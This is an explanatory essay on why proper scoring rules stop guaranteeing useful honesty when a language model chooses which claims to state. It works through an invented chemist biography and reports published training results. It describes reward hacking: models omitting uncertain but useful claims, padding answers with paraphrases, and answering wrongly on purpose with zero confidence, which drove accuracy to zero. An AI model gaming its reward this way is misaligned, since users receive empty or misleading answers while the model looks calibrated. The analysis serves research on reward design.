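# Why proper scoring rules stop guaranteeing useful honesty when a model chooses which claims to state

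## How proper scoring rules reward honest confidence, and what a long answer changes

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets one score if it rains and another if it stays dry. The rule is proper if she expects no other report to score higher than the probability she believes, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score lower. Statisticians and meteorologists developed these rules from 1950 onwards to keep forecasters honest. In the 2020s, AI researchers began using them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to state how sure they are of their answers. But a model that writes several paragraphs also chooses which claims to include, and therefore which claims are scored.

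### One claim, one probability

The most familiar proper scoring rule comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wrote that forecasters who find the grading system easier to analyse than the weather may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what they expect to happen. He wanted a scheme without that temptation, and he found one for probability forecasts.

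Take a single claim, meaning a statement that someone can check and find true or false. Write q for the model's confidence, the probability it attaches to the claim, and let a be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two rules that matter most here are:

Brier score: S(q, a) = −(q − a)²

Logarithmic score: S(q, a) = a log q + (1 − a) log(1 − q)

Higher is better for both the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a model that assigns 100% probability to a false claim receives a score of negative infinity. The Brier score ranges from −1 to 0. Brier originally wrote it as a penalty and summed it over rain and no rain, which doubles the figure.

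Now suppose that, as far as the model can tell, the claim is true with probability p. If it reports q, its expected Brier score is

E(q) = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and the derivative with respect to q is

E′(q) = 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q).

The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks only at q = p. This makes the Brier score strictly proper. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only at q = p.

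The expected Brier score equals −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the model is honest. The second term remains even then, and it is the expected honest score, the score a model can expect from a claim if it states its true probability. For a claim with p = 0.6, the expected honest score is −0.24. Reporting 0.9 would lower the expected score to −0.33, and reporting certainty would lower it to −0.40.

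Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and a instead of its square, the honest report of 0.6 would have an expected score of −0.48, while a report of 1.0 would have a higher one, −0.40. A model trained on that rule would learn to report every hunch as a certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery give the general definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Let S(P, Q) be a forecaster's expected score when she reports the distribution P and the outcome follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, and the name "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general characterisation of proper scoring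 rules, for finitely many outcomes, in 1956.

For a yes-or-no claim the family has a simple description. Write G(p) for the expected honest score. Leaving technical conditions aside, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex (a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it) and the scores are

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

Setting G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and any other convex curve gives another proper rule. Unless the curve is a straight line, the expected score for an honest report varies with p. Under the Brier score, it is 0 for a claim the model is certain about and −0.25 for one it considers 50% likely.

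### Calibration

Researchers usually judge a model's confidences by their calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidences match how often its claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. The common measure is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin.

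Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Brier gave an example of ten actual daily forecasts, and it rained on three of the days. Someone who had said "30%" every day would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In Brier's penalty form, where lower is better, that constant forecast scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The constant forecast lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of a forecast on particular outcomes. They hold that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and sharpness, provided the forecaster has to answer every question.

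### Who picks the question

That proviso is easy to miss because it is only implicit in the mathematics. The inequality S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) has the same Q on both sides, so it compares different reports about one uncertain event. It doesn't determine whether an honest report about an easy event will outscore an honest report about a hard one, but the expected honest score above shows that it often will.

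This hardly matters for weather forecasters. Brier's formula starts from n given occasions, and a forecaster can't skip a day because it looks difficult. The set of occasions does matter when comparing forecasters, though. Gneiting and Raftery average scores over "a fixed set of forecast situations" and point out that two averages are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations. Some places and seasons are more predictable than others, so a mediocre forecaster in a desert can easily outscore an excellent one on a stormy coast.

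Short question answering is close to the weather case because the model doesn't choose the question, though it does choose its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give one answer and one confidence for each question in a dataset. The reward added the Brier score to a point for a correct answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, expected calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%).

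### How graders score a long answer

A long answer has no single truth value to plug into the formula, so graders split it into claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and checked every relevant claim against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of the claims in an answer that are true. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, because a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 claims on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

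Humans did that first round of checking for about $4 per biography. Language models now do most of this work. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several tools, including SAFE, which uses a model to split the answer into facts and run web searches on each one. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and VeriFastScore extracts and checks claims in roughly one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model. In the factuality tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the earlier model o3 lists the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then use a browsing tool to check the claims in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure.

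Both steps introduce errors, probably more in the checking than in the splitting. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking method for veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 split passages reviewed by hand, mostly minor ones such as a slight shift in meaning. On real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that human reviewers agreed with its automatic grader on 75% of claims, although a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. Better graders would reduce these errors but would not address claim selection, the model's choice of which claims to state, because even a perfect grader can only grade what the answer contains.

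Splitting an answer into claims also reveals calibration errors that averaging can hide, because too much confidence in one claim can cancel too little in another. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models and found calibration generally worse for single claims than for whole answers. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the best method of estimating confidence had a calibration error of 5.6 percentage points for whole answers and 10.0 for single claims.

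The last step is to combine the scores. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, treat this as a design choice of its own, after splitting the answer and scoring the pieces. With a scoring rule S and n claims, the obvious options are the sum and the average:

Sum: S(q₁, a₁) + … + S(qₙ, aₙ)

Average: the same sum divided by n

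Training methods use both, and mixtures of the two:

- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, have the model put a confidence after every sentence and average a logarithmic score over the sentences.
- Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a sum to reward truth rather than confidence: each true claim earns a point and every claim, true or false, costs 0.6, a charge meant to stop the model from piling up poor claims.
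- *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a term close to factual precision to the logarithm of the number of true claims, plus a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

In all of these, the model controls n. An average and a count can move in different directions. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the GPT-5 release, gpt-5-thinking had a lower share of incorrect claims than o3 (4.5% against 12.7%) but also fewer correct claims per response (7.2 against 7.7). The difference in correct claims is small and could have many causes, but a reader who saw only the error rates would not know about it.

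### From a score to an incentive

Reinforcement learning turns such a score into an incentive. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update does not depend on why an answer scored well, so training reinforces choosing claims that are easy to score well on as much as it reinforces well-judged confidence.

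Liu and Wang ran into this when they considered using the Brier score as a reward for long answers. Sampled answers to one prompt contain different claims, and they argue that differences in reward come mostly from this variation rather than from the quality of the confidences. To address this, they trained confidence on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences. Zhang and colleagues saw the freedom to change claims as an advantage, because it lets the model "revise content for better calibration". This helps when the model drops a false sentence, but the reward would also favour dropping a useful but uncertain one. Zhang and colleagues add other reward terms, including one for informativeness, to protect the quality of the text. For evaluation, they also test the model on fixed text, where it supplies only the confidences, which restores the weather forecaster's situation.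 Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, restore it during training by scoring a reader's forecasts on separately drawn questions.

### A chemist in five claims

For example, a user asks for a short biography of a chemist (an invented one), and the model has five candidate claims to choose from. Each claim has a probability assigned by the model and a baseline probability, which is what a reader or reference model would give the claim before seeing the answer.

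| | Claim | Model's probability | Reader's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She worked in chemistry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | She was born in the 1920s | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C | She was born in 1924 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| D | She moved to Geneva | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| E | She won a national prize | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The reader asked about a chemist, so they already know claim A. Claims B and C both give the birth date, B to the decade and C to the year. Anyone born in 1924 was born in the 1920s, so C can never be more probable than B, for the model or for the reader. The reader's 0.01 for C comes from spreading the 0.10 for B evenly over ten years. The model's probability for claim E is about 0.5, but the claim would still be a large update for a reader who had given it 0.05.

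A model whose probabilities are well calibrated and always honestly stated can still build 31 different answers from these five claims, ranging from one claim to all five. The total score ranks these answers, which propriety alone does not do, and a model trained on that total can raise it in three ways without misreporting any probability. Omission is leaving out a relevant claim because stating it would lower the score, as when the biography never mentions the prize. Padding is adding trivial, repeated or irrelevant true claims to raise the score, such as following claim A with a remark that chemistry is a science. Narrowing is cutting down what a claim says so that it is more likely to be true, as when the model writes "the 1920s" although its best guess is 1924.

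## Why the guarantee fails when the model picks the claims

Omission, padding and narrowing have a common cause. Honest claims differ in expected score, and a model that chooses what to write can favor the claims with higher expected scores.

### What an honest claim is worth

Trainers who use the Brier score as a reward often subtract the squared error from a constant:

R(q, a) = k − (q − a)²

For example, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to state a confidence with each answer, includes a term of this form with k = 1, so the term ranges from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0.

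The constant simply adds k to the expected honest score, which becomes k − p(1 − p).

When someone else has fixed the question, the constant k doesn't affect which report is best, because the model receives it whatever confidence it reports. The added term can even depend on the outcome. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) count two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by a positive multiple and an added function of the outcome. A trainer could add a bonus whenever it rains without changing the best forecast, because "the expert has no control over the realized outcome" (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024).

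A model writing a biography has some control over which claims are scored. It can't change whether the chemist won a prize, but it can drop that claim and write that she worked in chemistry, which it assigns a probability near 1. It also controls how many times it receives k, because it gets k for each claim it states and nothing for a claim it leaves out. So k becomes a reward for each claim, and the other term, p(1 − p), becomes a penalty for uncertainty. The model can avoid most of that penalty by writing about something easier.

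### The chemist's biography under an average

The table shows k − p(1 − p) for each of the five claims about the invented chemist. These figures, and the other calculations about her below, were worked out for this example and don't come from a published source.

| | Claim | Probability | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She worked in chemistry | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.2500 |
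| B | She was born in the 1920s | 0.95 | −0.0475 | 0.0525 | 0.2025 |
| C | She was born in 1924 | 0.60 | −0.2400 | −0.1400 | 0.0100 |
| D | She moved to Geneva | 0.70 | −0.2100 | −0.1100 | 0.0400 |
| E | She won a national prize | 0.50 | −0.2500 | −0.1500 | 0 |

Suppose the grader averages the scores of the claims in the answer. A biography with all five claims has an expected score of about k − 0.150. Dropping the prize raises it to k − 0.124, dropping the birth year as well raises it to k − 0.086, and dropping Geneva too raises it to k − 0.024. If the model also drops the decade, the score is k, the highest expected score any answer can have. The best biography under this reward is therefore claim A alone, "She worked in chemistry", which the reader knew before asking.

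The value of k doesn't affect this result, because adding a constant to every claim's score changes the average by that same constant, however many claims there are. Zhang and colleagues, for example, add 1 for each sentence before averaging, which gives the model no incentive to write more sentences. Their other reward terms may offset the incentive to give short, safe answers. The average is also undefined for an empty answer, so the grader has to choose a score for it. If that score is below k, the model does best by writing only claim A.

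The closest published result is about human forecasters. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) studied websites where volunteers forecast world events and choose which questions to answer. They prove that a forecaster who wants a good average Brier score should skip every question whose probability is closer to 50% than a cutoff set by her current average. For example, suppose her average penalty is 0.09. The expected penalty on a question with a probability of 10% or 90% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so she should answer only questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%. She should skip a question with a probability of 30%, even if she knows that this probability is exactly right.

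A second theorem in the same paper shows that if this forecaster reports anything between 30% and 70%, her average gets worse whichever way the event turns out, because even the lucky outcome carries a penalty of more than 0.09. She can learn to avoid reporting real uncertainty without thinking about expected values, since her average worsens every time she does it. A model in training would get the same signal.

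Sempere and Lawsen accept that choosing questions can direct a forecaster's effort to where it is useful, but they argue that a platform that needs answers to particular questions shouldn't reward skill at finding easy ones. I expect the problem to be worse for a language model, because it can write claims that nobody would have asked about, while a forecaster has to choose from questions that somebody thought worth asking.

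### The same biography under a sum

A sum behaves differently because k counts once per claim. With k = 0, no claim can raise the total, since claim A is worth zero and the other four are worth less than zero. An empty answer also gets zero, so it is at least as good as any other answer and better than any that includes a claim the model is unsure of.

With k = 0.1, claims A and B have positive expected scores and the other three have negative ones. The best selection from the table is therefore A and B, that she was a chemist and was born in the 1920s, with a total expected score of 0.1525. In general, a claim has a positive expected score if p(1 − p) is less than k, which for k = 0.1 means a probability above about 89% or below about 11%. But the model can also repeat a claim in different words, writing that she was a chemist, that chemistry was her field, that her work was in chemistry,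 and so on. Ten such paraphrases score 1.0, more than six times as much as the best selection of distinct claims.

With k = 0.25, no claim has a negative expected score. The claim about the prize breaks even, and the full biography has an expected score of 0.5025. This solves omission in the narrow sense that the model no longer gains by leaving anything out. However, stating claim A in three different ways earns 0.75, more than the full biography, while telling the reader only what they already knew.

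Sempere and Lawsen also describe a human version of this. At the time, forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so the scoring rewarded answering as many questions as possible. One of the two, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

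A grader could respond by deleting duplicates and capping the length. Real answers do have limited length, but a cap brings back the problem with averages. If the model may state only two claims, k adds the same 2k to every pair's score, and the best pair is A and B. If it may state three, it adds Geneva. The birth year and the prize come last at any value of k, because k changes how many claims are worth stating but not their order.

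Economists have used this kind of payment deliberately. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) mentions earlier work on proper scoring rules that give uninformed experts a negative expected payoff and informed ones a positive payoff, so that only the informed choose to report. This is sensible when someone else can answer instead, but when one model writes the whole answer, nobody else supplies the claims it leaves out.

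### Why another proper scoring rule doesn't help

The Brier score isn't to blame for any of this, because the expected honest score is convex under every proper rule. To see why, take a proper rule S and fix a report q. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected score for that report is

pS(q, 1) + (1 − p)S(q, 0),

which is a straight line when plotted against p. Every possible report gives one such line. Under a proper rule, an honest model gets the highest line at each value of p, so the expected honest score traces the upper edge of the whole collection. An upper edge made of straight lines can bend only upwards.

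*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same shape from the curve's slope. At any confidence p, the slope equals the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong. Higher confidence raises the first reward and lowers the second, so the slope increases with p. For the Brier score, the slope is 2p − 1, which is negative below 50% and positive above it.

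A convex curve from 0 to 1 reaches its highest value at one of the two ends. So under any proper rule, no honestly reported claim has a higher expected score than a claim the model knows to be true or one it knows to be false. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the two ends tie. The logarithmic score also ranks the chemist's claims in the same order as before (A, B, D, C, E), though the constant would have to reach about 0.69 before the prize broke even.

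No strictly proper rule can give every honest claim the same expected score. A rule that did so would leave the model no reason to prefer one honest claim over another, but strict propriety requires the curve of expected scores for honest reports to bend everywhere. The curve is flat only when a rule gives the same score whatever the model reports, and such a rule gives the model no reason to be honest.

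Adding a bonus or penalty that depends on the outcome changes the slope of the expected-score curve but not its curvature. If a trainer subtracted one point for every true claim to discourage obvious truths, the expected honest Brier score would become p² − 2p. That is −1 for a certain truth and 0 for a certain falsehood, so the model would do best by stating things it knows to be false and giving them 0% confidence.

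The convexity is useful because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* puts it, "more informed experts should have higher expected scores". If a forecaster can't change the question, the only honest way to become more certain is to learn something, and a convex curve rewards her for it. Suppose the model expects that researching the prize will leave it either 90% sure that the chemist won it or 90% sure that she didn't. The research then raises its expected Brier score for that claim from −0.25 to −0.09, a gain of 0.16. But replacing the claim about the prize with "She worked in chemistry" gains 0.25 and requires no research.

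### Honest confidence without honest selection

Part of the original guarantee survives. For an answer with n claims, the expected total is

[k − p₁(1 − p₁)] + … + [k − pₙ(1 − pₙ)] − [(q₁ − p₁)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)²].

The confidences appear only in the last bracket, and honesty makes that bracket zero whichever claims the model has chosen. Dividing by n to get an average doesn't change this. Some claims depend on others, as the birth year depends on the decade, but expected values add whether or not the claims are independent. So a model that maximises this reward can't gain by misreporting its confidence in anything it says.

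The scoring rule no longer gives the model any incentive to state the claims the reader needs. The expected score of an honest claim depends only on p and k, not on the reader's question or the baseline probability. If the model is 70% sure that the chemist moved to Geneva and 70% sure that her street had a bakery, the two claims have the same expected score, even if the reader asked where she lived. The claim about the prize would raise the reader's probability from 5% to 50%, but it has the lowest value in every column of the table.

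The word "honest" can describe a model's confidence or its selection of claims. Honest confidence means that each stated probability is the one the model holds. Honest selection means choosing claims because the reader needs them, regardless of how they are likely to score. Proper scoring rules reward honest confidence but not honest selection. Calibration tests don't measure honest selection either. If an evaluator checked many biographies containing only claims like A and B, they would find that the certain claims were always true and the 95% claims were true 95% of the time, and would report no calibration error.

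Readers sometimes want a model to leave out claims it isn't sure about, but a reader who sees "50%" next to the prize can decide whether to ignore it. Omitting the claim removes that choice. The cutoff is also in the wrong place, because it depends on the trainer's constant and not on how much a mistake or an omission would matter to the reader. At k = 0.1, the model omits Geneva both for someone who is mildly curious and for someone trying to trace the chemist's papers.

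To account for the reader, the score needs some information from outside the model's own list of claims. Band and colleagues get this information from separately drawn questions, and other methods compare each claim with a baseline probability.

### Adding a reward for being right

Many training methods also pay for correct answers, which might seem to fix the problem. Damani and colleagues, for example, use the reward a − (q − a)². They write out the expected reward for an honest report as

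p(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − p)(−p²),

and a few lines of algebra reduce this to p².

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over hypothetical users who differ in how confident the model must be before it should answer. For a user with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1. The model answers whenever its stated confidence q is at least t. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a reward of 2qa − q². When q equals p, the expected reward is again p².

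For the chemist, the five claims now score 1.00, 0.90, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.25. If the scores are averaged, stating claim A alone is still best, at 1.00 against 0.60 for the full biography. If they are summed, every claim that has any chance of being true raises the total. The full biography scores about 3.0, but four paraphrases of claim A score 4.0. The decade scores two and a half times as much as the year, so a model with room for only one of them should choose the vaguer one.

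Damani and colleagues prove that, among honest reports, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. This is what a trainer wants when the question is fixed, because the answer most likely to be correct is the best answer. But when the model chooses which claims to state, the same reward favours the safest claim, even if it is as uninformative as saying that a chemist was a chemist.

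Subtracting a penalty for each claim, as Liu and Wang do with a simpler reward, limits the length of the answer without changing how the claims rank. With a penalty of 0.3 per claim here, the claim about the prize would score −0.05 and the model would omit it, but every paraphrase of claim A would still earn 0.7.

The correctness reward does remove one incentive, which is to state claims the model knows are false. Under the plain Brier score, a known falsehood given 0% confidence scores as well as a known truth given 100%. Under p², the falsehood scores 0 and the truth scores 1. This matters even when the model can't choose the question, because it can still choose a wrong answer. Some models trained without the correctness reward did this in Tan and colleagues' single-answer experiments.

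## Answering wrongly on purpose to be well calibrated

A model can exploit a proper scoring rule even when someone else sets the question, as long as it chooses the answer that it then rates. Suppose a user asks what year a chemist was born. The model's best guess is 1924, and if it honestly reports 60% confidence in that guess, its expected Brier score is −0.24. If it instead answers "1724" with 0% confidence, it scores 0, the best possible Brier score. The model has reported its confidence honestly, but the user gets a useless answer instead of a decent guess.

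Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its calibration error was also zero.

One way to prevent this is to apply the reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, so that training doesn't act on the answer directly. Accuracy then stayed at 62%, but the confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had only a 53% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% for random guessing. With a reward for correctness added to the Brier score, this chance was 69%. However, the correctness reward has to be large enough, and there is an exact condition for that.

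### When trying pays

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. They want it to meet three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: if the answer is right with probability p, the model does best by reporting q = p.
- Best effort: the expected honest score, E(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

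The third condition is there because a model can always make itself less accurate. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it can cut that to 30% by writing gibberish half the time. It gains from doing so whenever honestly reporting a 30% chance of being right has a higher expected score than honestly reporting a 60% chance.

Their Theorem 1 turns these conditions into something a trainer can check. In its weak form, which allows ties, a smooth reward meets all three exactly when there is a function h such that

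f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q), with h(q) ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1,

and f(0) ≥ g(0), taking limits where necessary. If h is negative everywhere, the reward also meets the strict form, with no ties.

The first line follows from proper scoring, which requires the derivative of p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) with respect to q to be zero at q = p. This gives p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, which rearranges to the equality above. The sign of h makes q = p a maximum. It also makes f increasing and g decreasing, so proper scoring implies interpretability.

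Best effort requires that the expected honest score never falls as confidence rises. The slope of that score is f(p) − g(p), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong, and it is smallest at zero confidence. A trainer therefore only has to check that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The Brier score alone fails this test because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0. Adding one point for correctness raises the right answer's score to 0, which ties the wrong answer's, so the reward just passes. If the trainer keeps the one point but doubles the Brier term, perhaps hoping for better calibration, the right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the reward fails again.

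With the doubled term, the expected honest score is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. A model that is 40% sure of its best answer expects −0.08 if it gives that answer honestly, and 0 if it writes something certainly wrong with zero confidence. It should therefore give up on every question where its best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If the trainer multiplies the Brier term by some other k above 1, the cutoff is 1 − 1/k.

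The curve p(2p − 1) is lowest at 25%. Between 25% and 50%, a model scores slightly higher by becoming slightly more accurate, but it would score higher still by giving up. This matters to trainers who want a model to decline when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues show how to modify a reward so that best effort holds only above a chosen confidence, which they describe as the point below which declining is better. Applied to the Brier-plus-correctness reward with a choice of 25%, their method gives an expected honest score of (p − 0.25)², which falls until 25% and doesn't return to its starting value until 50%. If the grader marks "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the model would do best by declining up to 50%, twice the intended cutoff.

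### Why the logarithmic score is riskier

Damani and colleagues had already proved a version of this result for rewards that give a fixed bonus λ for a right answer and subtract a penalty S(q, a). Such a reward favours the answer most likely to be right exactly when S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every confidence q. For the Brier penalty, the left side is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough.

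For the logarithmic penalty, the left side is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. A right answer given with 1% confidence incurs a penalty of about 4.6, and at still lower confidence the penalty can outweigh any bonus. With a bonus of one point, Tan and colleagues calculate that answering wrongly on purpose scores better on average whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

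Damani and colleagues state the requirement as a bounded scoring rule, but the inequality limits only the penalty for being right after expecting to be wrong. When that penalty is too large, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues test gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident error has no limit, but it still satisfies the inequality because a right answer always scores at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence.

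### Rewards built from abstention thresholds

Another way to arrive at safe rewards starts from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

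To get a reward for stated confidence, imagine that the model faces every threshold at once and answers at those below its stated q. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, then

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Equal weights give the reward with the unlimited penalty described above. Weights of 2(1 − t), which count low thresholds more heavily, give Damani and colleagues' reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues reached the same reward by averaging over users with different thresholds, because their payoffs equal the quiz's payoffs multiplied by 2(1 − t), plus a term that depends only on t.

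Every reward built this way passes the test, because at zero confidence the model declines at every threshold and both integrals are zero. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any reward that meets the weak conditions is one of these integrals plus two constants, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

### What models did in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards and compared its accuracy on questions of varying difficulty. The clearest results come from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question originally had ten passages, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The researchers removed two passages from each question. Easy questions kept both useful passages, medium questions lost one, and hard questions lost both, so the model had to answer them from memory.

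| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Correctness + log | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Brier or log alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The doubled Brier term reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This roughly matches the theory, since more of the hard questions fall below the 50% cutoff. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. This is less misleading than inventing a wrong date, but the model could have given its best guess and labelled it unlikely.

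The usual measures of confidence improved as the answers got worse. Across all three difficulty levels, doubling the Brier term lowered the average squared error of the confidences from 0.20 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 42% to 29%. With the full logarithmic term, the squared error was 0.04 and accuracy was below 10%. An evaluator who compared the models only on squared error would have chosen the least accurate one.

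The scaled logarithmic reward in the table also fails the theoretical test, but the model trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone. This is because the model could not state a confidence low enough for a wrong answer to earn more than a right one. The researchers scaled the logarithm by 1/log 202, or about 0.19, and at that scale a wrong answer earns more only at confidences below 1/203. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the grader converted to a probability, with 0 becoming 1/202. Trainers who prefer the logarithmic score can get the same protection by limiting how close to 0 or 1 a confidence can go.

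Other results fit the theory less well. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term and the full logarithmic term both drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled Brier term barely affected accuracy. Even on BigMath's hard questions, accuracy was 32% with or without it, although the model should have earned a higher reward by giving up on many of them. Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast with the logarithmic score. In a toy task, their model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities after seeing at most five earlier draws. It soon gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time. On HotpotQA, accuracy with the same reward was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% for the Brier version.

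One possible explanation is that a model can't learn to give up unless it sometimes does so by chance during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. They studied this as an obstacle to good calibration, but it would also make "Unknown, 0%" hard to discover. If so, an unsafe reward that is harmless in one training run could cause a collapse in another, where the questions are harder or the model tries more varied answers.

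The same obstacle limits what a safe reward can achieve. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and compared the model's results on two mathematics tests. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Why best effort doesn't carry over to long answers

Best effort is the right condition for a single question because all the possible answers address the same request. The claims in a biography address different requests, so a reward that rises with p rules out deliberate falsehoods but still favours safe truths such as the chemist's field.

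The condition also doesn't specify how many claims the model should state. Tan and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to f and g preserves all three of their conditions, but in a summed score that constant determines how many claims are worth stating. For example, if the trainer subtracts half a point from both f and g in the Brier-plus-correctness reward, the reward still satisfies Theorem 1, but the model should now leave out Geneva, the year and the prize.

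When the question is fixed, a model that gives up still has to submit something. The grader can mark "Unknown" as wrong, and the trainer can then set the rewards so that an honest attempt earns more than giving up. But a model writing a biography can leave out the prize entirely. The biography then contains no wrong answer about the prize, so neither f nor g applies.

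## Leaving out difficult claims

A model can raise an averaged score by leaving out uncertain claims, as in the chemist's biography. Suppose an answer has n claims with an average expected score of m, and the model could add one more claim with an expected honest score of s. The average would become

m + (s − m)/(n + 1),

which is higher than m if s is above m and lower if s is below it. So a model that maximises the average should leave out any claim that would score worse than the rest of the answer does on average, however useful the claim is.

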